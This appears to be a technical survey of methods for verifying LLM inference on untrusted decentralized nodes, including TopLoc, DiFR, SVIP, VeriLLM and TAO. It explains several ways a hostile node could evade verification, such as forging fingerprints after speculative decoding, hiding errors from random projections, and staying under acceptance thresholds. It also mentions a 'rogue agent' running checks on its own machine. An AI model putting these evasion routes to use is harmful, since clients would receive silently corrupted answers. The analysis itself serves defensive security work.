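Bans work only if a banned operator can't return under another name. Sarmenta calculates that if a saboteur leaves and rejoins after every l results, the average error rate can be as high as roughly f/(s·l). At s = 5% and l = 20, this equals f, so the checks may achieve nothing. Someone who can create many identities at once can also raise f and outvote honest nodes. Requiring a deposit for each identity makes both tactics more expensive.

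Finally, someone trustworthy has to hand out the jobs and count the votes. BOINC treats every volunteer's machine as possibly malicious but trusts the project's own servers, as *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) explains. A Petals client can do both from its own computer. A rogue agent could too if it had one machine it could rely on, since comparing activations takes far less computing power than producing them.

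### Gaia's test of peer consensus

The Gaia network applies majority agreement to text. Each node runs a whole model, and nodes in the same group, called a domain, are supposed to use the same model and reference documents. A popular domain can have more than 1,000 nodes. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking all the nodes in a domain the same questions and looking for those whose answers differ from the rest.

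They tested this in April 2025 with three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B), each on its own node. Each node answered 20 factual questions 25 times. Another model converted every answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. For each question, they measured the distance between two models' average lists and divided it by how much one model's lists varied. The ratio averaged 32 between the two Gemma models and 65 between Llama and either Gemma model.

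These ratios look much too high. In the published formulas, the distance adds up the squared differences over all 1,536 dimensions, while the variation averages them. This inflates the ratio by a factor of about 39, the square root of 1,536. If the calculation followed the formulas, the ratios on a common scale are only about 0.8 and 1.7. Averages over 25 answers may still distinguish the models, but the result gives little reason to think that a single answer would identify the model.

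Yuan and colleagues also set up every node themselves and gave each a different model. The experiment therefore had no group of peers running the same model, and it didn't measure how much such nodes differ on different hardware when all are honest. No node tried to avoid detection. The results show that different models tend to answer differently, but not that a network can pick out a dishonest node.

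In the planned system, validators approved by Gaia's governing organisation would send questions to the nodes over 12-hour periods. Nodes whose answers differed from the others' could be suspended or lose their deposits. This might well catch operators who run a cheaper model all the time. It would probably miss a hostile node that answers the test questions properly but alters its replies to one client. If most nodes in a domain switched to the same cheaper model, the honest nodes would be the outliers and could be penalised instead.

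### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Borzunov and colleagues intended the deposits they proposed for Petals as rewards for finding errors. A node that made a deposit might charge a higher price. For each request, the node would publish a cryptographic hash of its input and output, a short value that changes if even one bit of the data does. Anyone with the input could then repeat the work and compare hashes. Whoever found a mismatch would receive the deposit if a trusted third party confirmed the error. The checker might be a suspicious client or a "bounty hunter" who sends requests to many nodes to look for errors.

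Rounding differences between honest nodes also change the hash, so the third party would have to decide whether a mismatch came from rounding or cheating. Zhang and Wang avoid this problem by requiring fixed-point arithmetic or software that reproduces every rounding step exactly, which would probably slow GPUs a lot.

Bounty hunting also works less well as cheating becomes rarer. If a check costs 1 point and a pledge is worth 1,000, hunters break even when one output in 1,000 is wrong. If hostile nodes corrupt only one in 10,000, hunters lose points and will presumably stop checking.

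Networks can instead pay verifiers for every check, but then a verifier can collect the fee by approving everything without checking anything. This is called the lazy verifier problem. If 99% of outputs are correct, a verifier who always approves is right 99% of the time. Suppose a share b of outputs is wrong, a real check costs C, and the penalty for approving a wrong output is S. Skipping the check is more profitable whenever b·S < C. Successful checking lowers b, which strengthens the incentive to skip checks. In a related finding, Zhang and Wang report that in most existing decentralized systems, a validator's best strategy is to cheat some of the time.

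The network could use ringers, planting enough wrong outputs to keep b above C/S, so that a lazy verifier would lose more in penalties than it saved. With C = 1 and S = 100, slightly more than one output in 100 would need to be a plant. Someone would have to produce wrong outputs that verifiers could not recognise as plants.

The network can also require verifiers to submit their own results instead of a yes or no, but this works only if they can't copy someone else's. In Zhang and Wang's general protocol, the results stay hidden until every verifier has finished. Gaia's validators would encrypt their reports for a time, presumably for the same reason. VeriLLM goes further and makes verifiers commit to their computed values before they learn which ones they must reveal. None of this stops a verifier who is working with the hostile node, since the node can give the verifier the wrong result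 to submit.

A client that checks its own requests has no reason to skip checks, because it suffers from the errors it misses, but most clients lack the model weights needed to check.

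## Checking by fingerprint: locality-sensitive hashing of activations

A verifier that compares activations directly must receive a lot of data. For every 32 tokens, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, produces 262 KB. A node can instead send a fingerprint, a short summary of the activations that the verifier checks against its own recomputation.

The cryptographic hashes that Petals' developers proposed are short enough, and they work well for data that machines only copy. In the training run that *INTELLECT-2* describes, each node hashed the weights it downloaded and discarded them if the hash differed from the published one. But each node computes its own activations, and rounding differs between nodes, so a verifier that compared hashes of activations would reject nearly all honest work.

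Rounding the numbers before hashing them doesn't help much. The values 0.4999 and 0.5001 are almost equal, but they round to 0 and 1. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token at its last layer. If each had a one in a thousand chance of rounding differently on two honest machines, the machines would get the same hash only 1.7% of the time.

A locality-sensitive hash gives similar inputs similar outputs. In the standard definition, a randomly chosen hash function h satisfies, for distances r < R and probabilities p > q,

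Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≥ p if x and y are at most r apart,

Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ q if x and y are at least R apart.

Work on language models uses the term more loosely. The verifier measures how much two fingerprints differ and accepts any difference within a tolerance, rather than requiring them to be equal.

### How TopLoc builds and checks a fingerprint

*TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint developed at Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on other people's GPUs. The node runs the model as usual and keeps each token's last hidden state, the activation that the output head turns into token probabilities. With Llama 3.1 8B, 32 tokens produce 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. The node picks the 128 largest and notes their positions. Large values make a steadier fingerprint because a rounding error of a given size changes them by a smaller proportion.

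The node then finds the polynomial P that passes through all 128 points, where x is a position and P(x) is its value. It treats each 16-bit value as a whole number and does the arithmetic modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. This keeps every coefficient exact and small enough for two bytes. The positions must also wrap around, so the node picks a modulus that keeps all 128 distinct and stores it in two more bytes. The total is 128 × 2 + 2 = 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the 262 KB.

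With a polynomial, the node doesn't have to send the positions, which would need at least 17 bits each and roughly double the size of the fingerprint. The verifier runs the model on the finished text, finds the positions of its own 128 largest values, and evaluates P there. If the node ran the same model on the same text, most of these positions match the node's, and P returns the node's values at them. At any other position, P returns an arbitrary number.

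Finally, the verifier compares P's values with its own. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with an exponent for the scale and a mantissa for the digits. The verifier counts the pairs of values whose exponents match, then takes the mean and median difference between the mantissas in those pairs. The node fails if too few exponents match or if the mantissas differ too much. Some exponents will differ even in honest work, because two nearly equal values, such as 7.99 and 8.01, can lie on either side of a power of two.

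The documentation for Prime Intellect's *TOPLOC* software includes a demonstration with four values per fingerprint. After the developers raised every activation by 1%, all the exponents still matched, and the mantissas differed on average by one or two of the smallest possible steps.

### A worked example with eight numbers

Suppose that the last hidden state has only eight numbers, at positions 0 to 7:

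0.4, 5.5, 0.2, 1.1, 13, 0.7, 3, 0.9

The node keeps the three largest, which are 13 at position 4, 5.5 at position 1 and 3 at position 6. It writes each number as 2^e · (1 + m/8), with exponent e and mantissa m, and gives it the code 8e + m. Then 13 = 2³ · (1 + 5/8) has code 29, 5.5 has code 19 and 3 has code 12.

The node needs a polynomial with P(4) = 29, P(1) = 19 and P(6) = 12. Working modulo 37, it is

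P(x) = 21 + 9x + 26x².

For example, P(4) = 21 + 36 + 416 = 473, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 37. The fingerprint is the three coefficients 21, 9 and 26.

An honest verifier on another GPU gets slightly different numbers, but the three largest are in the same positions. It evaluates P at those positions and decodes the results.

| Position | Node's value, from P | Verifier's value | Exponents | Mantissa difference |
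|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 14 | 3 and 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.25 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

All the exponents match and the mantissas differ by less than one step on average, so the node passes.

Now suppose the node ran a different model from the one it promised. The verifier runs the promised model and finds the three largest values, 13, 4.5 and 2.5, at positions 4, 2 and 7. The polynomial gives 13 at position 4, but P(2) = 32 and P(7) = 26 decode to 16 and 10 instead of 4.5 and 2.5. Only one of the three exponents matches, so the node fails.

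### Why checking costs less than generating

Checking finished text in one prefill is faster than generating it, largely because the verifier reads the weights from memory less often. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 GB. A GPU that generates 500 tokens one at a time reads those 16 GB 500 times, while a verifier reads them once and applies them to all 500 tokens together.

A busy server answers many clients at once and shares each read of the model's weights among them, so prefill has less of an advantage over decode. *DiFR* puts the usual advantage at 3 to 5 times. *INTELLECT-2* gives a maximum of 100 times, but the typical saving in a later run by Prime Intellect was 25 times. How much a check saves therefore depends on how efficiently the node was generating. The advantage should be larger in a layer-split swarm, because decode has to send data across the network for every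 token, which a verifier with the whole model avoids.

Making the fingerprints slows a node only slightly. In the INTELLECT-2 run, it reduced the number of tokens generated per second by about 1%, with the CPU processing the fingerprints while the GPU continued with the next tokens.

### What TopLoc caught, and three limits

Ong and colleagues tested TopLoc on three models of similar size (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and INTELLECT-1). They swapped one model for another, altered the prompt, and changed the numerical precision. TopLoc rejected every altered run and accepted every honest one, even when the node and verifier used different GPUs or attention kernels.

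These are large changes, though. Ong and colleagues list low-precision inference as a limit, because a model compressed to 8 bits may differ from the original by little more than rounding on an honest node does. Of the later papers, *INTELLECT-2* describes TopLoc as reliable at catching compressed models, but *DiFR* reports that TopLoc's single threshold for all models misses them. The problem seems to be the threshold rather than the information in the fingerprints, because *DiFR* also reports that separate classifiers trained on each model's TopLoc fingerprints caught 4-bit compression almost perfectly within a few tokens.

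A second limit is that a malicious client could make an honest node fail the check and lose its deposit. Some prompts make rounding errors grow unusually large, and the client could search for such prompts and send them to the node.

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the text and a large one checks it, exposes a more basic gap. A dishonest node can have the small model write everything, then run the large model once over the result to get a perfect fingerprint. The node still needs enough memory for the large model, but it avoids that model's slow decoding.

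*DiFR* notes that a fingerprint shows only that the text and the activations belong together, so a node can write any text it likes and then compute genuine activations for it. This limitation matters more with a hostile node than with one that cuts costs. Suppose a client asks whether a contract contains a penalty clause. A hostile node can answer "no" whatever the contract says, run the promised model over that answer, and pass the check.

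The INTELLECT-2 validators tried to close this gap by checking the probability that the large model gave to each token. When the large model writes the text, most of these probabilities are near 1. When a small model writes it, a second cluster appears near 0, from tokens the large model would rarely choose. The validators also rejected answers that ended where the large model gave stopping a probability below 10%, since a node can save work by ending early. These checks are better suited to catching a node that swaps the whole model than one that changes a single word in a long answer, because one false word adds only one improbable token, or none if the large model also gave that word a fair probability.

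### Checking which token the node picked

A stricter method fixes the random numbers in advance. Language models usually choose tokens at random, according to their probabilities. Many programs do this by adding random noise, called Gumbel noise, to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed for the noise can work out which token the node should have picked.

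Suppose the model's scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe" are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0, and the noise is 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.3, so the node should return "no". Rounding differences of 0.01 wouldn't change that. The gap from the best total is 0.3 if the node returns "yes" and 2.7 if it returns "maybe". Token-DiFR, the first of two methods in *DiFR*, averages these gaps over many tokens. It doesn't need a fingerprint because it checks the text directly. Honest nodes and verifiers agreed on more than 98% of tokens.

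The results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a cheating node scores worse than one from an honest node, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models tested, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC of 0.999 using 300 tokens. It needed about 3,000 tokens to reach 0.998 when the node compressed only the cache, to 8 bits.

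Token-DiFR also did well in a test that resembles occasional sabotage, in which the researchers altered 1% of tokens by picking at random from the model's top candidates. With Llama 3.1 8B, modest batches were enough to detect this. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap failed to detect it when the choice was between the top two candidates, because so few tokens were affected. A score that counted only the largest gaps separated the honest and altered batches perfectly, but needed 10,000 tokens.

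That verdict applies to a batch, but a client often cares about one sentence. Even in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier's settings completely ruled out about 4 tokens in 10,000, presumably because those tokens lay just at the cut-off. At that rate, an honest 500-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one such token, so a verifier that punished nodes for a single impossible token would punish many honest ones.

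The method also requires the node to accept a seed from outside, unless the client asks the model to always choose the most likely token, which uses no randomness. *DiFR* audited five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq and SiliconFlow matched what they advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A provider could pass such an audit by running the advertised model only for requests without randomness.

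*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes a use of shared noise on Reliquary, an open network that pays strangers to generate text for training a model with 9 billion weights. Over 11 days, 161 accounts contributed 15.75 billion tokens that the trainer used. The verifier counts how often its own choice of token matches the node's, leaving out positions where one token is almost certain. The match rate averaged 97.9%. In laboratory tests, the rates for honest nodes on five types of graphics card differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, while 8-bit compression lowered the rate to about 97% and 4-bit compression lowered it to about 85%.

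Reliquary accepts an answer if at least 90% of these tokens match and no single gap is too large. A hostile node that otherwise matches as well as the average could therefore replace roughly 8% of the uncertain tokens and still pass. Fanucci and El Hassani acknowledge that they can't guarantee detection of a node that stays within these limits. Their trainer learns from its own choice wherever the two differ, and it doesn't pay for mismatched tokens. A client who reads the answer gets no such correction, and replacing 8% of the uncertain tokens is more than enough to change its meaning.

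### Random projections of activations

Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, is a fingerprint like TopLoc but simpler. Let a be the last hidden state, with D numbers. The node and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, with k rows and D columns, where k is much smaller than D. The node sends f = Pa, the verifier computes f̂ = Pâ from its own activation â, and the score is the distance

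d = ‖f − f̂‖.

This works because random projections approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so two activations that are far apart will usually have fingerprints that are far apart too. Every number in the hidden state contributes to f, whereas TopLoc uses only the largest values.

The table shows how many tokens each method needed to reach an AUC of 0.99 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers tested only certain batch sizes, so the true minimum may be lower.

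| Change by the node | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit compression of the model | 300 | 1 |
| 8-bit compression of the cache | 3,000 | 8 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 | Not reached |
| Slightly more random choices (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | Not reached | Not reached |

Comparing activations gives evidence at every token, even where both machines pick the same token and comparing tokens would give none. But if a node samples with the wrong seed, its activations are still correct for the text it wrote, so an activation fingerprint can't be expected to catch the error. *DiFR* recommends comparing both tokens and activations where the stakes are high.

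Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TopLoc for the same accuracy. To detect cache compression in Llama 3.1 8B at an AUC of 0.9999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.375 bytes per token and TopLoc needed 0.75. To detect it in Qwen3-30B-A3B at an AUC of 0.999, when the node had an A100 and the verifier an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TopLoc needed 32. All of these fingerprints are tiny next to the activations that a layer-split swarm sends anyway, so I doubt that size would decide between the two methods.

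The shared seed could become a weakness if a swarm used such fingerprints between stages. With D = 4,096 and k = 32, a node can change its activation in 4,064 independent directions without changing the fingerprint. A hostile node that had the seed beforehand could confine its error to those directions and send the altered activation to the next stage. The verifier should therefore reveal the seed only after the node has committed to its activation.

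### SVIP's secret-based check

TopLoc and DiFR both require someone to run the model again. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that spares the client this work. A trusted platform trains two small networks. The first turns the last hidden states for a prompt into a vector of about 4 KB, and the second predicts a label from that vector. The client computes the correct label from the prompt and accepts the node if the prediction is close. The platform trains both networks only on the promised model's hidden states, so they should predict badly from another model's.

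Without a further safeguard, a node can skip the model and search directly for a vector that gives the right label. This worked 99.9% of the time. SVIP therefore makes the label depend on a secret that the platform gives the client. The node receives only an encoded form of the secret. It needs this encoded form to compute the vector, but the encoding doesn't directly reveal the label.

Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion weights against six substitutes with at most 7 billion. SVIP wrongly rejected 3.0 to 4.4% of honest replies and accepted fewer than 3% of dishonest ones. Thirty queries are enough to bring both error rates below one in 100,000 if the node behaves the same way in all of them. With Llama 2 13B, a check took the client less than 0.01 seconds, and the client's networks needed 1.4 GB of GPU memory.

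An attacker who sees enough examples can still defeat SVIP. One attack trains an adapter that makes a small model's hidden states resemble the large model's. In tests with Llama 2 13B, SVIP withstood this for about 400 prompts under the same secret, so the platform has to keep changing secrets. A second attack uses examples to recover secrets from their encoded form. It recovered none with 10,000 examples, but with a million it recovered 85% of the secrets for Llama 3.1 70B. Sun and colleagues suggest retraining the networks after 200,000 secrets, which takes less than 1.5 hours on one GPU.

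SVIP protects a client against a provider that never loads the promised model. It protects much less against a hostile node, because the vector depends only on the prompt. A node could run the promised model over the prompt, return the correct vector, and then send any answer. The tests also used only smaller models as substitutes, so they don't show whether SVIP would detect a lightly altered copy of the promised model.

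### TopLoc v2 and Prime Intellect's runs

Prime Intellect has used TopLoc with strangers' machines in at least two large projects. In the INTELLECT-2 run, each node ran a whole model with 32 billion weights and uploaded files of its text with fingerprints. Trusted validators checked a random selection of the files, usually within a minute. If a file failed, its node lost its deposit and had to leave the pool. Nodes couldn't choose which problems to solve, because each node's address and the number of files it had submitted determined its problems.

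The second project split larger models across several machines, which TopLoc hadn't originally been designed for. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announces a new version, TopLoc v2, with three additions:

- If the last stage's output passes, the validator accepts the work of the whole group.
- If it fails, the validator replays the stages in order, finds the first faulty node and withholds that node's reward.
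- The validator checks token choices with reproducible Gumbel noise, much as Token-DiFR does.

The first rule is reasonable because an early node's errors usually carry through to the last hidden state, where a single fingerprint can reveal them. Errors within the tolerance at that point would still pass.

The third addition is essential in a chain, where the last node picks each token and sends it back to the first. A hostile last node can pick any tokens it likes, and the honest nodes will process them correctly. The fingerprint would then match even though the hostile node wrote the answer while holding only one stage, and only a check on token choices could catch this.

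Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs produced four million samples over three days. TopLoc v2 penalised nodes 37 times. Prime Intellect gives this as a false positive rate of 0.000925%, which is 37 divided by four million, so it apparently regards every penalty as a mistake. The rate is impressively low for such varied hardware. But if every penalty was a mistake, the run caught no confirmed cheats, so the result doesn't show how many a validator would catch. Prime Intellect trained its later model INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 GPUs instead of volunteers' machines.

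### Who can run the check, and which node it identifies

For both TopLoc and DiFR, the verifier needs the model's weights and the full text. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) object in *TensorCommitments* that this takes a lot of GPU memory and exposes the model's internal states. The need for weights also rules out checking companies that keep theirs secret, unless they check themselves. It's awkward for a Petals client too, who joined the swarm because the model was too large for one machine. Prime Intellect could run dedicated validation servers, but then everyone would have to trust it.

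A verifier doesn't need to hold the whole model in memory. Prefill can take the whole text through one stage before starting the next, so the verifier can load the stages from disk one at a time. At 3 GB per second, reading all 352 GB of BLOOM takes about two minutes. That is far too slow to check every answer while the client waits, but fast enough for occasional spot checks on a machine with a modest GPU. A rogue agent could do the same if it had a copy of its own weights and one computer it trusted.

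A fingerprint from the last layer can show that the final result is wrong, but not which of 22 stages caused the error, even if the verifier can run the whole model. To find the faulty stage, the verifier needs a fingerprint of every node's output, so that it can look for the first one that doesn't match. At TopLoc's size, these fingerprints would add about 180 bytes per token for the whole chain, which is negligible beside the activations themselves. But if the third node's fingerprint matches and the fourth node's doesn't, the fourth node isn't necessarily at fault. The third node may have sent a correct fingerprint to the verifier and a corrupted activation to the fourth node, which then did its own work properly. Unless the two nodes have some record of what passed between them, the verifier may punish the wrong one.

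## Finding which node was wrong: commitments, disputes and numerical tolerance

A client that detects a wrong answer can discard it and retry, but the same node may spoil the next answer too. To prevent that, the client has to attribute the error to a specific node. If it can establish only that one of 22 nodes misbehaved, it has to avoid all 22, including the 21 honest ones. If this happened often, it could drive more honest nodes than hostile ones out of the swarm.

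Shi and colleagues distinguish two ways a check can fail. In a detection failure, the check accepts a corrupted run. In an attribution failure, it rejects the run but attributes the fault to an honest node or to no node.

### How an early error can incriminate a later node

Suppose a chain of three stages works on a single number. Stage 1 doubles its input, stage 2 multiplies by 1.5 and stage 3 multiplies by 4. For an input of 1, the correct results are 2, 3 and 12. The verifier allows a difference of 0.1 for rounding. Node 1 is hostile and sends 2.05 instead of 2, while the other two nodes compute correctly.

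| Node | Sent | Difference from a correct run of the whole chain | Difference from a correct run on the input it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

A verifier that reran the whole chain from the prompt would find nodes 1 and 2 within the tolerance and node 3 outside it, so it would wrongly blame node 3. SENTINEL warns of the same effect in training.

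Replaying each stage on the input it actually received is fairer. Node 3 received 3.075, and four times 3.075 is 12.3, which is what it sent. Node 2 passes in the same way. Replay therefore clears both honest nodes, but it doesn't flag node 1, because its error of 0.05 is within the tolerance. If node 1 had sent 2.2, replay would have flagged only node 1.

### Records of what passed between nodes

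Replay requires a reliable record of what passed between the nodes, because node 1 could claim to have sent the value 2 while node 2 claims to have received something else.

Digital signatures settle most such arguments. Before node 1 sends its activation array, it computes a cryptographic hash of the array and signs the hash with a secret key, so anyone can confirm that node 1 signed it. Node 2 hashes the array it receives and starts work only if the two hashes match. Rounding differences don't affect this check, because node 2 hashes a copy of the array and doesn't recompute it.

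The signed hash is a commitment, a short value that binds node 1 to one array. Node 1 can no longer show the verifier one array and send node 2 another, because both have to match the same hash. If node 1 signs a wrong array, a replay of stage 1 can expose the error. If node 2 later claims it received a different array, it won't have node 1's signature for that array. A dispute can still delay an answer, though not corrupt it, if node 2 refuses an array on the grounds that the hash doesn't match. An outsider can't tell whether node 1 sent bad data or node 2 is lying.

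To check even one number against a plain hash, a verifier needs the whole array. A Merkle tree avoids this. The node hashes each piece of data separately, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. For four pieces a, b, c and d,

root = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) ).

To prove that c belongs to the tree, the node reveals c, H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)). The verifier hashes c, combines the result with H(d), combines that with H(H(a), H(b)), and checks that the final hash matches the root. To substitute a different c, the node would have to find other data with the same hash, which is infeasible with a good hash function.

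These proofs stay short even for large amounts of data. For a 640-token text, one stage of Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, outputs about 2.3 million numbers, or 4.6 MB at 16 bits each. In a tree over all of them, the proof for one number takes 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. But a valid proof shows only that the node hasn't changed its numbers since it published the root. A node can build a valid tree over wrong numbers, so someone still has to redo some of the work.

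### VeriLLM's verifiers

Wang and colleagues designed VeriLLM around records of this kind. A coordinating program, the scheduler, chooses one node to run each stage of a request and several others to verify it. It chooses them with a verifiable random function. Nobody else can predict the function's output, but anyone can check it afterwards, so the scheduler can't secretly favour certain nodes. Activations pass from stage to stage through the scheduler. For every token, the node that ran the stage signs the Merkle root of its output, and the scheduler adds its own signature and keeps a copy.

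When the text is finished, each verifier receives the stored input for its stage and processes all the tokens in one prefill. Because each verifier starts from a stored input, an earlier node's error doesn't count against a later one, and the verifiers of different stages can work at the same time.

The order of the remaining steps is designed to catch verifiers who skip the work:

1. Each verifier publishes the Merkle root of its own result for the last token.
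2. The scheduler sends it the original node's output. The verifier compares the two and commits to a verdict, which stays hidden for now.
3. The random function selects positions in the last token's activation.
4. The verifier reveals its verdict and its numbers at those positions, with Merkle proofs.

A verifier that made up its numbers will fail the last step and lose its deposit. Only verifiers whose numbers match get paid. If a share α of a verifier's numbers is wrong, the chance that n random positions all look right is at most (1 − α)^n. To keep this chance below δ, the system needs

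n ≥ (1/α) · ln(1/δ)

positions. With α = 10% and δ = 1%, that is 47. An invented activation would be wrong almost everywhere, so a handful would be enough.

The scheduler also sends live work and verification jobs in the same format, so that a node can't be careful with only one of them. Both begin with a prefill, but only a live request goes on to decode, so a node that receives a decode step can infer that a client is waiting for the answer. The shared format should work better against lazy verifiers than against a hostile node, which can wait for a decode step before misbehaving.

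In tests with Qwen2.5 7B, differences caused by hardware were easy to distinguish from those caused by compressing the model. Of 3,584 numbers compared between a Mac and an Nvidia graphics card, 1,240 were identical when both machines ran the full model, but only 29 were when the Nvidia card ran a compressed version. Wang and colleagues also tested four kinds of cheating: 8-bit compression, stopping early, forging the output and lazy verification. VeriLLM detected each more than 99.8% of the time, on average within three seconds. Without the Merkle commitments, 17% of tampering with stored activations went unnoticed. These results are good against cost-cutting, but the tests didn't include a small change aimed at one answer.

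Wang and colleagues measured an average verification overhead of 0.78% of inference, close to their estimate of about 1%. Their timings for a single request look less favourable. Generating 128 tokens from a 512-token prompt took 1,278 milliseconds, while the verifiers' prefill took 33, relaying and signing took 46, and the blockchain steps took 15. The prefill alone is 2.6% of the generation time, and all three together are 7.4%. Sending the data could take longer in a swarm of home computers. A verifier in the middle of the chain has to download 4.6 MB of input for a text of this length. At 20 megabits a second, that takes almost two seconds, longer than the whole request took in the test.

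### What one honest verifier can do

Wang and colleagues argue that a single honest verifier is enough to expose a wrong result. That requirement is much easier to meet than an honest majority. If 10% of nodes are hostile and three verifiers check a stage, all three are hostile 0.1% of the time, while at least two are hostile 2.8% of the time.

However, the honest verifier has to be assigned to the stage where the error arose, be online, and receive the real stored input. Even then, VeriLLM accepts a result if most of the verifiers accept it, so a lone honest verifier would be outvoted and would have to submit a cryptographic proof of the error. Wang and colleagues themselves call such proofs impractical for models of this size, although a proof about a small part of the computation might be feasible.

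VeriLLM also allows appeals to a larger committee, but only by the node that ran the stage, and only after a rejection. This protects honest nodes from hostile verifiers. It doesn't help a client when a hostile committee has accepted a wrong answer. The formal analysis therefore assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest, a stronger condition than one honest verifier per task.

### TAO narrows a dispute to one operation

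VeriLLM assigns verifiers to every request, whereas *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a result becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set period. One node runs the model and publishes a commitment to the model, the input and the output. A challenger reruns the model and can open a dispute if its own output differs from the node's by more than the tolerance.

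The dispute relies on the fact that software represents a neural network as a sequence of operators, which are basic steps such as a matrix multiplication. The tested models had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. The accused node divides the sequence into N parts and commits to the input and output of each. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the first one whose output is outside the tolerance. By picking it, the challenger accepts the earlier parts, so both sides agree on the input to the disputed one. They repeat this process on the disputed part until a single operator is left.

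For V operators, this takes about log_N V rounds. With BERT-large, an older language model, it took about 11 rounds when N was 2 and about three when N was 12 or more. Across four models, the challenger's computation during the dispute was 0.4 to 1.2 times that of a full run of the model.

The two sides then need a rule for how far the operator's output may differ from a recomputed one. Yao and colleagues use two kinds of limit. One comes from the theory of rounding. Suppose the operator adds n numbers x_1, …, x_n. Each rounding changes a result by at most a fraction u, which is 2^−24 (about 6 × 10^−8) for 32-bit numbers. The error in the sum is then at most

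((n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)) · Σ|x_i|.

For 4,096 numbers, this limit is 0.024% of Σ|x_i|. The error would come close to it only if nearly every rounding went the same way. If rounding errors are independent and average zero, they largely cancel, and the error stays below about 4u√(n − 1) · Σ|x_i| with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 numbers, this second limit is 0.0015% of Σ|x_i|, which is 16 times tighter.

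The other limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on several types of GPU and recorded how much each operator's output differed between each pair of GPUs. They kept the largest differences and multiplied them by three for safety. For the two language models they examined, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. The theoretical limit needs no vote, but the measured limit requires a committee to rerun the operator and vote on whether the result is within it, so most committee members must be honest.

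To test the limits, Yao and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the model and the limits and tried to make the model choose a particular wrong output. The table shows how often this worked. The ranges cover targets that differed in how likely the model was to choose them before the attack.

| Limit | BERT-large | ResNet-152 (image classifier) | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
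| Theoretical, assuming independent errors | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main figure for theoretical bounds, 2.4%, therefore applies to the version that assumes independent errors. Limits that are certain to cover all honest rounding let through far more attacks. The measured limits still stopped every attack when the researchers made them two or three times looser, and they raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. Zero successes in 1,250 attempted targets is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.24%.

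TAO added only 0.3% to the latency of Qwen3-8B, measured by running the same 32-bit model with and without deterministic settings in standard software. This figure doesn't include the challengers' work or the overhead of using 32-bit numbers, which would double BLOOM's memory from 352 to 704 GB. Most language models run with 16 bits or fewer. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, a single rounding error can be about 65,000 times larger than in 32 bits, so honest machines differ more, the tolerance has to be wider, and the 0% result may not hold.

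TAO's financial incentives also depend on that result. In an example from Yao and colleagues, 5% of results face a challenge or a random audit, which is enough to deter cost-cutting if the penalty is large. Because their own attacks failed, they assume that an effective targeted attack would cost far more than the node earns. If a cheaper attack exists, 95% of the corrupted results would become final without being checked.

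### The tolerance dilemma

Every check that allows for rounding has to balance what Shi and colleagues call completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a run by honest nodes passes, and soundness means that the check rejects a corrupted run and identifies the node responsible. Honest nodes can lose their deposits over rounding differences between GPUs if the tolerance is too tight, while a hostile node can corrupt results without penalty if it is too loose.

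This balance is harder to strike in long chains. If an honest stage wrongly fails one check in 1,000, then 2.2% of honest requests through 22 stages raise a false alarm. Reducing that to one request in 1,000 requires a failure rate per stage of about one in 22,000. The tolerance must then be loose enough to accept much rarer rounding differences, which gives a hostile node at any stage more room to alter its output without being caught.

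Small samples have a similar effect. VeriLLM's full comparison accepts a result if fewer than 5% of the numbers have a different exponent, while the check on a few sampled numbers allows up to 8%.

Mixed hardware is another problem. TAO sets each limit by the largest difference between any two GPU types, so one unusual GPU can loosen the limit for everyone. A swarm could keep a separate limit for each pair, but a hostile operator might then buy whichever GPU has the loosest limit. New drivers and kernels can also push honest results outside the old limits. Yao and colleagues suggest approving configurations in advance and recalibrating when new ones arrive. A company could manage that more easily than a swarm that anyone can join.

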